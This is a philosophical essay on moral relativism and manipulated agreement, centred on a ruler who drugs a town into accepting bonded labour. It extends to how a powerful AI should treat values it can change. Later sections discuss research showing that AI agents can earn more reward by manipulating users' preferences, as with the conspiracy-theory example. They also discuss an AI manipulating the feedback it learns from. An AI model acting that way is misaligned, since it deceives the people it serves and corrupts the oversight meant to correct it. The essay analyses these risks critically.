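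A relativist might appeal to the reactions people would have if they were fully informed, rational and benevolent. Vallentyne says that conditions like these can reduce the problem of depraved reactions. But the drugged labourers in the town already know how they live, and they can reason as well as before. Only the requirement of benevolence is likely to exclude their new attitudes, and benevolence is a moral ideal. The relativist could appeal instead to the reactions people *ought* to have. *Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* notes that people can argue about whether slavery ought to make them angry. The drug may stop the labourers from feeling angry without changing whether they ought to. But the relativist then needs an account of this "ought" that the ruler can't alter.

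Michael Smith (1989), in the same symposium as Lewis, looked for such an account in reason. He proposed that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles. One candidate is that relieving someone's pain, when you can, is to some extent desirable. If this is a principle of reason, a drug that stops people from following it makes them reason badly, and we can ignore their conclusions as we would ignore a drunk person's arithmetic. No ruler could change such a principle, but it would not come from anyone's agreement either. Smith allows that there may be no such principles. In that case, he says, all judgements that acts are right would strictly be false, though we might settle for a more relativistic idea of rightness.

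Williams thought that his principle didn't come from a morality that exists before politics. On his view, governments exist to solve the problem of some people terrorising others. A government that offers its subjects nothing except its power to make them obey is part of that problem, and so is one that uses the same power to make them agree. This is a good reason to reject the ruler's claim to be justified, but it doesn't apply to a ruler who makes no such claim, and it doesn't explain what is wrong with the merchant.

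### Starting from before the influence

We could instead ignore everything that happened after the ruler began to interfere. Right acts would be those that the townspeople, as they were on the day before the drug, would accept after extrapolation. This gives a sensible verdict on the drug because the attitudes it produced are not counted.

Tom McCabe, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, raised a similar question about CEV. Imagine that the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" reprogram everyone to like murder, whether as murderer or victim. An AI might follow people's earlier preferences and reprogram them again. It might leave their minds alone and stop the murders, although this would distress everybody. Or it might adopt their new preferences and create more people for them to kill. McCabe asked whether the AI would extrapolate humanity's wishes once, when it was switched on, or keep recalculating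 as people changed.

One reader said he would like the AI to change everyone back and wasn't going to take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. The reply was that a time traveller from 1800 might refuse to listen to our arguments against slavery for the same reason.

The town shows why the date is hard to choose. Suppose bonded labour began 50 years ago, when an earlier ruler filled the schools with lessons about the sanctity of debt, and the present ruler drugged the wells last month. Starting from two months ago removes the effects of the drug but keeps those of the lessons, which are why many of the 900 approve. Starting from 51 years ago removes the lessons too, but most of today's townspeople weren't alive then. Those who were alive thought it acceptable for a man to beat his wife, so an early date removes later moral improvements along with the manipulation.

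Extrapolation might restore the improvements, if the people of that time would have rejected wife-beating after learning more and thinking about it. Whether they would have is as uncertain as any other claim about how people's values would develop, and could depend on the order in which they heard the arguments.

We can't apply the seemingly neutral rule "the last moment before anyone interfered" without deciding what counts as interference. The earlier ruler also built a road, which brought travellers with new ideas about marriage. If the road counts as interference, the town has to give up what it learned from the travellers. If it doesn't, we need to explain how the road differs from the lessons about debt. That requires an account of good and bad influence, which choosing a date was supposed to let us avoid.

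### Between argument and a drug

Most rulers change minds through schools and newspapers rather than mind-altering drugs. On the rigid reading, bonded labour stays wrong by the labourers' old standard whichever method the ruler uses. If that standard already covers how they would respond to good arguments, as it does for Yudkowsky, they might learn from an argument that they had misjudged the practice, but they couldn't learn this from a song or a drug.

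The other two repairs have to sort the methods:

| How the ruler gets the 100 to accept bonded labour | If we discount acceptance with the wrong causes | If we extrapolate from before he began |
|---|---|---|
| He shows them honest evidence that the poor can't borrow without bonds | It counts | It counts if they would still accept the practice after hearing the replies |
| His schools teach their children to read, and teach that debts come before liberty | Doubtful, because he runs the schools | The children keep the reading, and the lesson has to survive the case against it |
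| He hides the news that the poor borrow without bonds in other towns | It doesn't count if he hides the news to protect the practice | Extrapolation supplies the missing news |
| His songs and posters portray runaways as thieves | It doesn't count | Extrapolation leaves out their effects |
| He drugs the wells | It doesn't count | Extrapolation leaves out its effects |

If manipulation must involve lies or damage people's reasoning, it is hard to count controlling information as manipulation. The ruler can hide the news without telling the labourers anything false, and they may reason well from what they know. Extrapolation handles this case better than most, because it was designed to correct ignorance.

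Education is a harder case because a child without any outside influence would have no moral views to extrapolate. Williams's principle doesn't give a clear answer either. Every society teaches its children to accept its institutions, and most of us don't think this makes their later acceptance worthless. We might be more suspicious if the teachers punished questions, or if only the labourers' children had to learn the lesson about debt. Those suspicions would be reasonable, though the 900 may not share them.

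Another comment on Yudkowsky's post describes an AI with almost godlike powers that studies humans and then teaches philosophy classes. Its students find deep meaning in life, lose all desire to hurt one another, and cope better with whatever happens to them. The commenter asks what is wrong with this.

There may be nothing wrong with an AI teaching a class that convinces students bonded labourers should be freed. But an AI that understood people well enough to do this might also be able to convince a second class that the labourers should stay in bondage. If it could bring 95 out of 100 students round to either view, we could infer from their agreement only which class they had taken, not whether bonded labour is wrong. Whether or not we like the result, we can test a method of persuasion by asking if it would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. A drug that induces agreement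 fails this test, as do most songs and posters, while honest evidence usually passes.

Objectivists can easily explain why the test matters, since agreement that a teacher could have produced either way is no evidence of the truth. It is less clear why the test should matter to someone who thinks that agreement *makes* acts right, because he wasn't treating the students' agreement as evidence.

### What a relativist can still say

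If we are sure of the fourth step, the argument succeeds against the view that whatever a group accepts at a given time makes acts right for it at that time. It is weaker against other forms of relativism. An appraiser's-group relativist in another town judges the labour by his own group's standards, which the drug in the wells hasn't changed, so he can still call it wrong unless the ruler changes those standards too.

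Harman could repeat that a practice everyone accepts may still conflict with their other principles, so the ruler would have to change many of their attitudes. That would be harder, but a more powerful ruler could still do it. Wong could say that the practice breaches the limits on any true morality. He would need to rely on the limits that protect people's flourishing, because the ruler can secure acceptance without telling the labourers anything false.

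A relativist might also accept the third step and reject the fourth. They would say that bonded labour does become right for the town once the drug has worked, but that this is less shocking than it sounds, because calling it "right for the town" doesn't commit us to approving of it or to leaving the next town's wells unguarded. We are horrified because we judge the case by our own code, which the relativist may well share.

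The relativist can also point out that Norwegian kings imposed Christianity on their subjects around the year 1000, sometimes by force, and that many generations of Norwegians then sincerely accepted it. If acceptance never counts when a powerful agent has produced it, few existing moralities have any authority, and the ones by which we condemn the ruler may have none. The objectivist cannot persuade the altered labourers either, because they will be no more impressed by an objective moral fact than by a code they have stopped accepting.

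This position is consistent, and the last point is fair. The appeal to history is a problem mainly for people who think a morality gets its authority from acceptance. An objectivist can say that some of what the Norwegian kings taught was true and some was false, however they got people to believe it.

The problem with the position is clearest before the drug takes effect. Suppose a labourer learns on Monday that the ruler will drug the wells on Friday. He dreads both what the drug will do to his mind and the years of bondage that will follow. The relativist can agree with him that it will be wrong to drug the wells, but has to add that the years of bondage will be right for the town, because by then the labourer will have stopped objecting.

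## What a very powerful agent should do

The ruler who drugged the wells had shared the town's code before he changed it, so a relativist could at least say he broke it. A much more powerful agent might never have shared a code with anyone. Suppose such an agent arrives in the town, or somebody builds one there, and the 1,000 people can't harm or stop it. Does any agreement bind it? And if it wants to treat people well, whose values should it follow when its own acts change what people value?

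### Whether agreement binds the strong

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they can't resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights or property against us.

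Hume's reason was that the rules of justice are conventions, which people keep because everyone gains when others keep them too. I leave your harvest alone so that you will leave mine alone. Creatures who could never touch my harvest would have nothing to offer me in return. *Hume on Resentment* explains that he thought society requires a degree of equality, so our dealings with these creatures wouldn't count as society. He still describes those dealings in social-sounding terms such as command and obedience.

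He applied this to animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and so to abandon justice and even humanity. The word "imagine" suggests he thought they were mistaken. But on his account, justice protected the Indians only because they could still fight back.

Everyone in the town, owners and labourers alike, is in the position of Hume's creatures in relation to the new agent. Hobbes's point that the weakest can kill the strongest doesn't apply, because the townspeople can't kill this agent. They can only rely on it to treat them humanely. Hume could expect humane treatment from human beings because they feel sympathy, but an agent of another kind might feel none.

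Harman's theory offers even less. In his 1975 paper, he imagined beings from outer space who have no concern for human life or happiness, so the fact that an act would injure us gives them no reason to avoid it. He thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to injure us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would fight them as dreadful enemies without making that kind of judgement. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman suggests using a similar case, about Martians who land on earth, to find out whether someone is intuitively a relativist. An owner who has always dismissed the labourers' objections because they are outside the agreement should find the case uncomfortable, since the agent could dismiss his objections for the same reason.

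One reply is that the agent may care about people. If people build it, they can try to make it care, much as parents tell a small child that she ought to share before she sees any reason to. An agent that cares about us has a reason not to hurt us, even if we can't hurt it. But this concern secures only what Hume called humanity, not justice. Suppose a labourer has saved 30 coins and the agent takes them to buy medicine for someone who is ill. This may be kind on the whole, but the labourer can complain of injustice only if some rule that binds the agent makes the coins his.

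The agent could also commit itself to such a rule. On Harman's theory this takes only an intention to keep the agreement, which a strong agent can have as easily as a weak one. It might form the intention while it still needed people's help. But like the householder whose neighbours had rebuilt his house, it could drop the intention once it stopped being useful, and nobody could make it regret this. If its builders found a way to make the intention permanent, they would have to be very careful about the terms, since an agent permanently committed to the code of the 900 would keep the 100 in bondage.

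Neither objectivists nor Scanlon need the agent's consent to say that it ought not to enslave the town. But a machine that wants only paperclips could accept that enslaving people is wrong and do it anyway. Whichever theory is true, people's safety would depend on what the agent cares about or has committed itself to. If it didn't care about people and hadn't committed itself to not harming them, Harman would say that it was merely dangerous, while objectivists would say that it also did wrong.

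### Acts that change the values used to judge them

Even an agent that cares about people has to decide which of their values to serve, and the answer may depend on how the agent has already affected those people.

AI systems already shift opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. The advantage seems to come from the amount of information an AI can supply quickly, because an AI limited to human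 speed and message length only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This persuasion is impressive but far from control over moral judgement. A shift of about 13 points is modest, roughly half the opponents didn't change sides, and the experiment tested views on policies, not basic moral standards. The debaters had also chosen the positions they expected to argue best, so the result doesn't show that an AI could have persuaded the same people of the opposite view.

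Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to think about a stronger influence. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI that acts in steps and collects a reward at each one. The usual version has a single rule for scoring actions. Theirs has the following parts:

- the states the world can be in;
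- the "cognitive states" a person can be in, which cover preferences, beliefs and moods;
- the actions the AI can take;
- the probability that an action in given states of the world and the mind will lead to each possible new pair of states;
- a separate scoring rule for each cognitive state.

The same action can therefore score well by the values a person has today and badly by those he has tomorrow. The AI influences someone if its plan makes his values develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best by every set of values the person could come to have.

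In their main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. By his present values, each day of conspiracy theories scores −100 and each day of nothing scores +10. By the values he would have as a conspiracy theorist, the scores are +100 and −100. Over three days, the AI's choice depends on which values do the scoring:

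| Values that score each day | Conspiracy theories every day | Nothing every day | What the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has on that day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Conspiracy theories |
| Those he ends up with | 300 | 30 | Conspiracy theories |
| Those he began with | −300 | 30 | Nothing |

Under the first rule, the AI scores −100 on the day it influences Bob and 100 on each later day, when his new values apply. Over n days, that comes to −100 + 100(n − 1), compared with 10n for leaving him alone, so influencing him scores higher if n is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of values where the change can't be undone. If the AI could earn a higher average reward after the change than it could without it, then influence will score higher under this rule over a long enough period. Under the second rule, changing Bob's mind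 scores higher than leaving him alone even if the AI has only one day.

The third rule protects Bob, but only because he starts with sensible values. If he already believed conspiracy theories when the AI arrived, it would keep giving him more of them, and if he stopped believing them, it would try to change him back. The rule doesn't even remove the incentive to change people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that follows his original values would urge him to become one, and would keep encouraging him even after he became a poet and hated it.

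Carroll and colleagues examine five more rules. One has the AI look only one step ahead. It would then leave Bob alone, but it might serve clickbait, which pleases people at once and loses their trust later. Another has the AI score its acts by the values people would have had without it. This allows for ordinary growth, but the AI would still push Derek into poetry. A stricter rule forbids any plan that changes how people's values would have developed, and in most of the examples this means the AI can only do nothing. A fourth treats one set of values as correct, so somebody has to choose them.

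The last rule allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might come to have. If several plans pass, the AI picks one that can't be made better by some of those values without becoming worse by others. Each day of conspiracy theories loses 110 points by Bob's original values, so only doing nothing passes. The rule would also block any other influence that his original values opposed, although it sounds fair to all of his possible selves.

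That last point matters because some of this influence may be good. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob, yet many people would want the AI to respect Bob's old values and Diana's new ones. Similarly, the agent in the town could teach the 100 that they belong in bondage, or teach the 900 that the labourers should go free. If the numbers match in both cases, a rule based only on the numbers can't forbid the first and allow the second.

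These small invented examples show how each rule can fail, but not how often it would. The model also gives people no direct way to score the change itself. Bob might object to someone working on his mind even if he would like the result, and a model that included this objection could separate some of the cases. But counting objections wouldn't be enough, because the 900 might object just as strongly to lessons about freedom.

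### Keeping to existing conventions

A labourer runs away and asks the agent for shelter. The agent could avoid choosing between sets of values by following the town's existing conventions.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, recommend something like this for AI systems in general. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would end up agreeing. They treat it as optional, just as geometers can drop Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and study curved surfaces. They think conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together even though people don't share the same values. They conclude that an AI should learn what is appropriate in each setting, let communities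 adapt it to their own norms, keep learning from their feedback, and answer to many overlapping authorities.

An agent that does this doesn't have to discover the moral truth or predict what everyone would think after centuries of reflection. It also avoids using overwhelming power to impose a view that most people reject. These advantages hold whether or not people would eventually converge. Leibo and colleagues claim that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think, but they say convergence is an empirical question, and nobody has tested it under anything like ideal conditions. They treat coherent extrapolated volition as an example of the axiom, but their criticism is less effective against it because Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open where people's wishes diverge.

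But the town's conventions require the agent to send the runaway back. Leibo and colleagues accept that coercion can help hold a society together, with many people only behaving as if they agree. They do want local norms to respect wider constraints, such as the widespread condemnation of extreme acts like war crimes, which might be extended to bonded labour. But they defend these constraints as practical ways to protect pluralism and keep coexistence from breaking down, and the 100 may be too weak to threaten either. This is close to Hume's problem, because a concern for stability gives the agent more reason to satisfy people who can cause trouble than people who can't.

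Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists. They call their view pragmatism, by which they mean that norms vary but we can study rigorously how people manage to live together. That seems a fair description of their advice, but someone can know how to keep the peace between the 900 and the 100 without knowing whether the terms of that peace are just.

They also consider an AI that becomes powerful enough to manipulate the feedback it is supposed to learn from. They propose spreading feedback and authority widely, designing both to become stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, and preventing any one party from gaining overwhelming power. This is sensible advice for keeping an agent from becoming dominant, but it is less useful to one that already is and can change the conventions as easily as the ruler changed the code.

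### Earlier values or extrapolated ones

The agent might instead serve people's values as they were before it influenced anyone. The labourer who fears the drug in the wells would want this, because the agent would then gain nothing by making him content with bondage. Someone who cares about not being manipulated can hardly accept a policy that lets his manipulated self decide.

However, an early starting date would also make the agent ignore later moral improvements, including those of owners who had since turned against bonded labour. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns a man's values at the outset. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even though he would have come to question them.

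The agent could avoid some of this by using the values people would have had without it. The owners' new views would count if they would have reached them anyway. But the agent would have to work out how the town would have developed without it, and after the town had lived with the agent for fifty years, nobody could check the answer. And if the 900 would never have changed their minds on their own, the policy would not help the runaway.

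An agent that acted on people's extrapolated values, as CEV proposes, could treat him better. It would shelter him if those values favoured his freedom, even if most of the town still opposed it.

Carroll and colleagues place CEV among the rules that privilege one set of values. They see nothing wrong with such a rule if the values lead to good behaviour, but someone has to specify those values, and perhaps no real person will ever hold them. The townspeople would also have to trust the agent's account of these values. If it tells an owner that a better-informed version of him has agreed to free his labourers, he can't question that version to check. Bostrom's proposals for an AI guided by moral truth would similarly require people to trust what the agent said about morality.

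Leibo and colleagues worry that any attempt to implement a single vision will become coercive, because it will dismiss the views of people who don't fit. But freeing a labourer against his owner's will is also coercive, so coercion alone isn't a decisive objection. The objection is more serious if the agent has extrapolated badly and no one can correct it. The agent might win people's trust by explaining its reasoning, but a persuasive enough agent could do this even when it was wrong, just as the teacher can persuade students of either view.

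### Leaving moral change to people

The remaining policy is to let people change their own minds and protect the conditions in which they can do so. The agent would stop anyone from drugging the wells, make sure news from other towns got through, and protect people who spoke against the code, but it wouldn't campaign for a conclusion.

Relativists and objectivists both have reasons to favor a policy under which a very powerful agent doesn't manufacture moral agreement. A relativist who thinks manufactured acceptance doesn't count can give weight to acceptance the agent didn't manufacture. An objectivist can treat any agreement that emerges as better evidence of the truth, because the agent hasn't produced it. The policy also limits the damage if the agent is wrong about morality, since people can still discover things it has missed.

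But persuasion may be slow. If the town takes 30 years to abolish bonded labour, a labourer who is 25 when the agent arrives will be 55 before he is free, although the agent could have freed him the same day. The 900 can discuss the question at leisure while he remains in bondage. Anyone who thinks the labourer has a right to leave will find it hard to accept that he must wait for his owners to be persuaded.

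The agent also can't protect the conditions for free discussion without making moral judgements of its own. A bound labourer can't travel to hear how other towns manage, and he may be afraid to speak in front of the man who controls his food. To give him a real part in the discussion, the agent may have to shelter him before it has persuaded anyone. The 900 will complain, correctly, that it has taken sides. It has assumed that a labourer counts as much as a creditor, and Scanlon's test depends on the same assumption. The assumption doesn't come from the town's agreement, but it is smaller than a complete theory of right and wrong, because the agent can still leave the town to decide how the poor should borrow, or whether family comes before debts.

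The agent also cannot easily avoid influencing people. They will ask what it thinks about bonded labour. If they greatly respect its judgement, a plain answer might end the discussion, while a refusal to answer could keep useful evidence from them. It can probably come closest to leaving the decision to them by giving them the facts and the best arguments on each side, and by avoiding any method of persuasion that would work equally well for a false conclusion.

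Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" means in practice, and an agent this powerful may not be able to do nothing. The policy works best for disagreements that can wait, such as how the town should divide the cost of repairing its road, but the runaway needs an answer now. If the agent shelters him, it acts on a judgement that most of the town rejects. If it sends him back to avoid influencing anyone, the owners may reasonably conclude that it sees nothing wrong with what they do.
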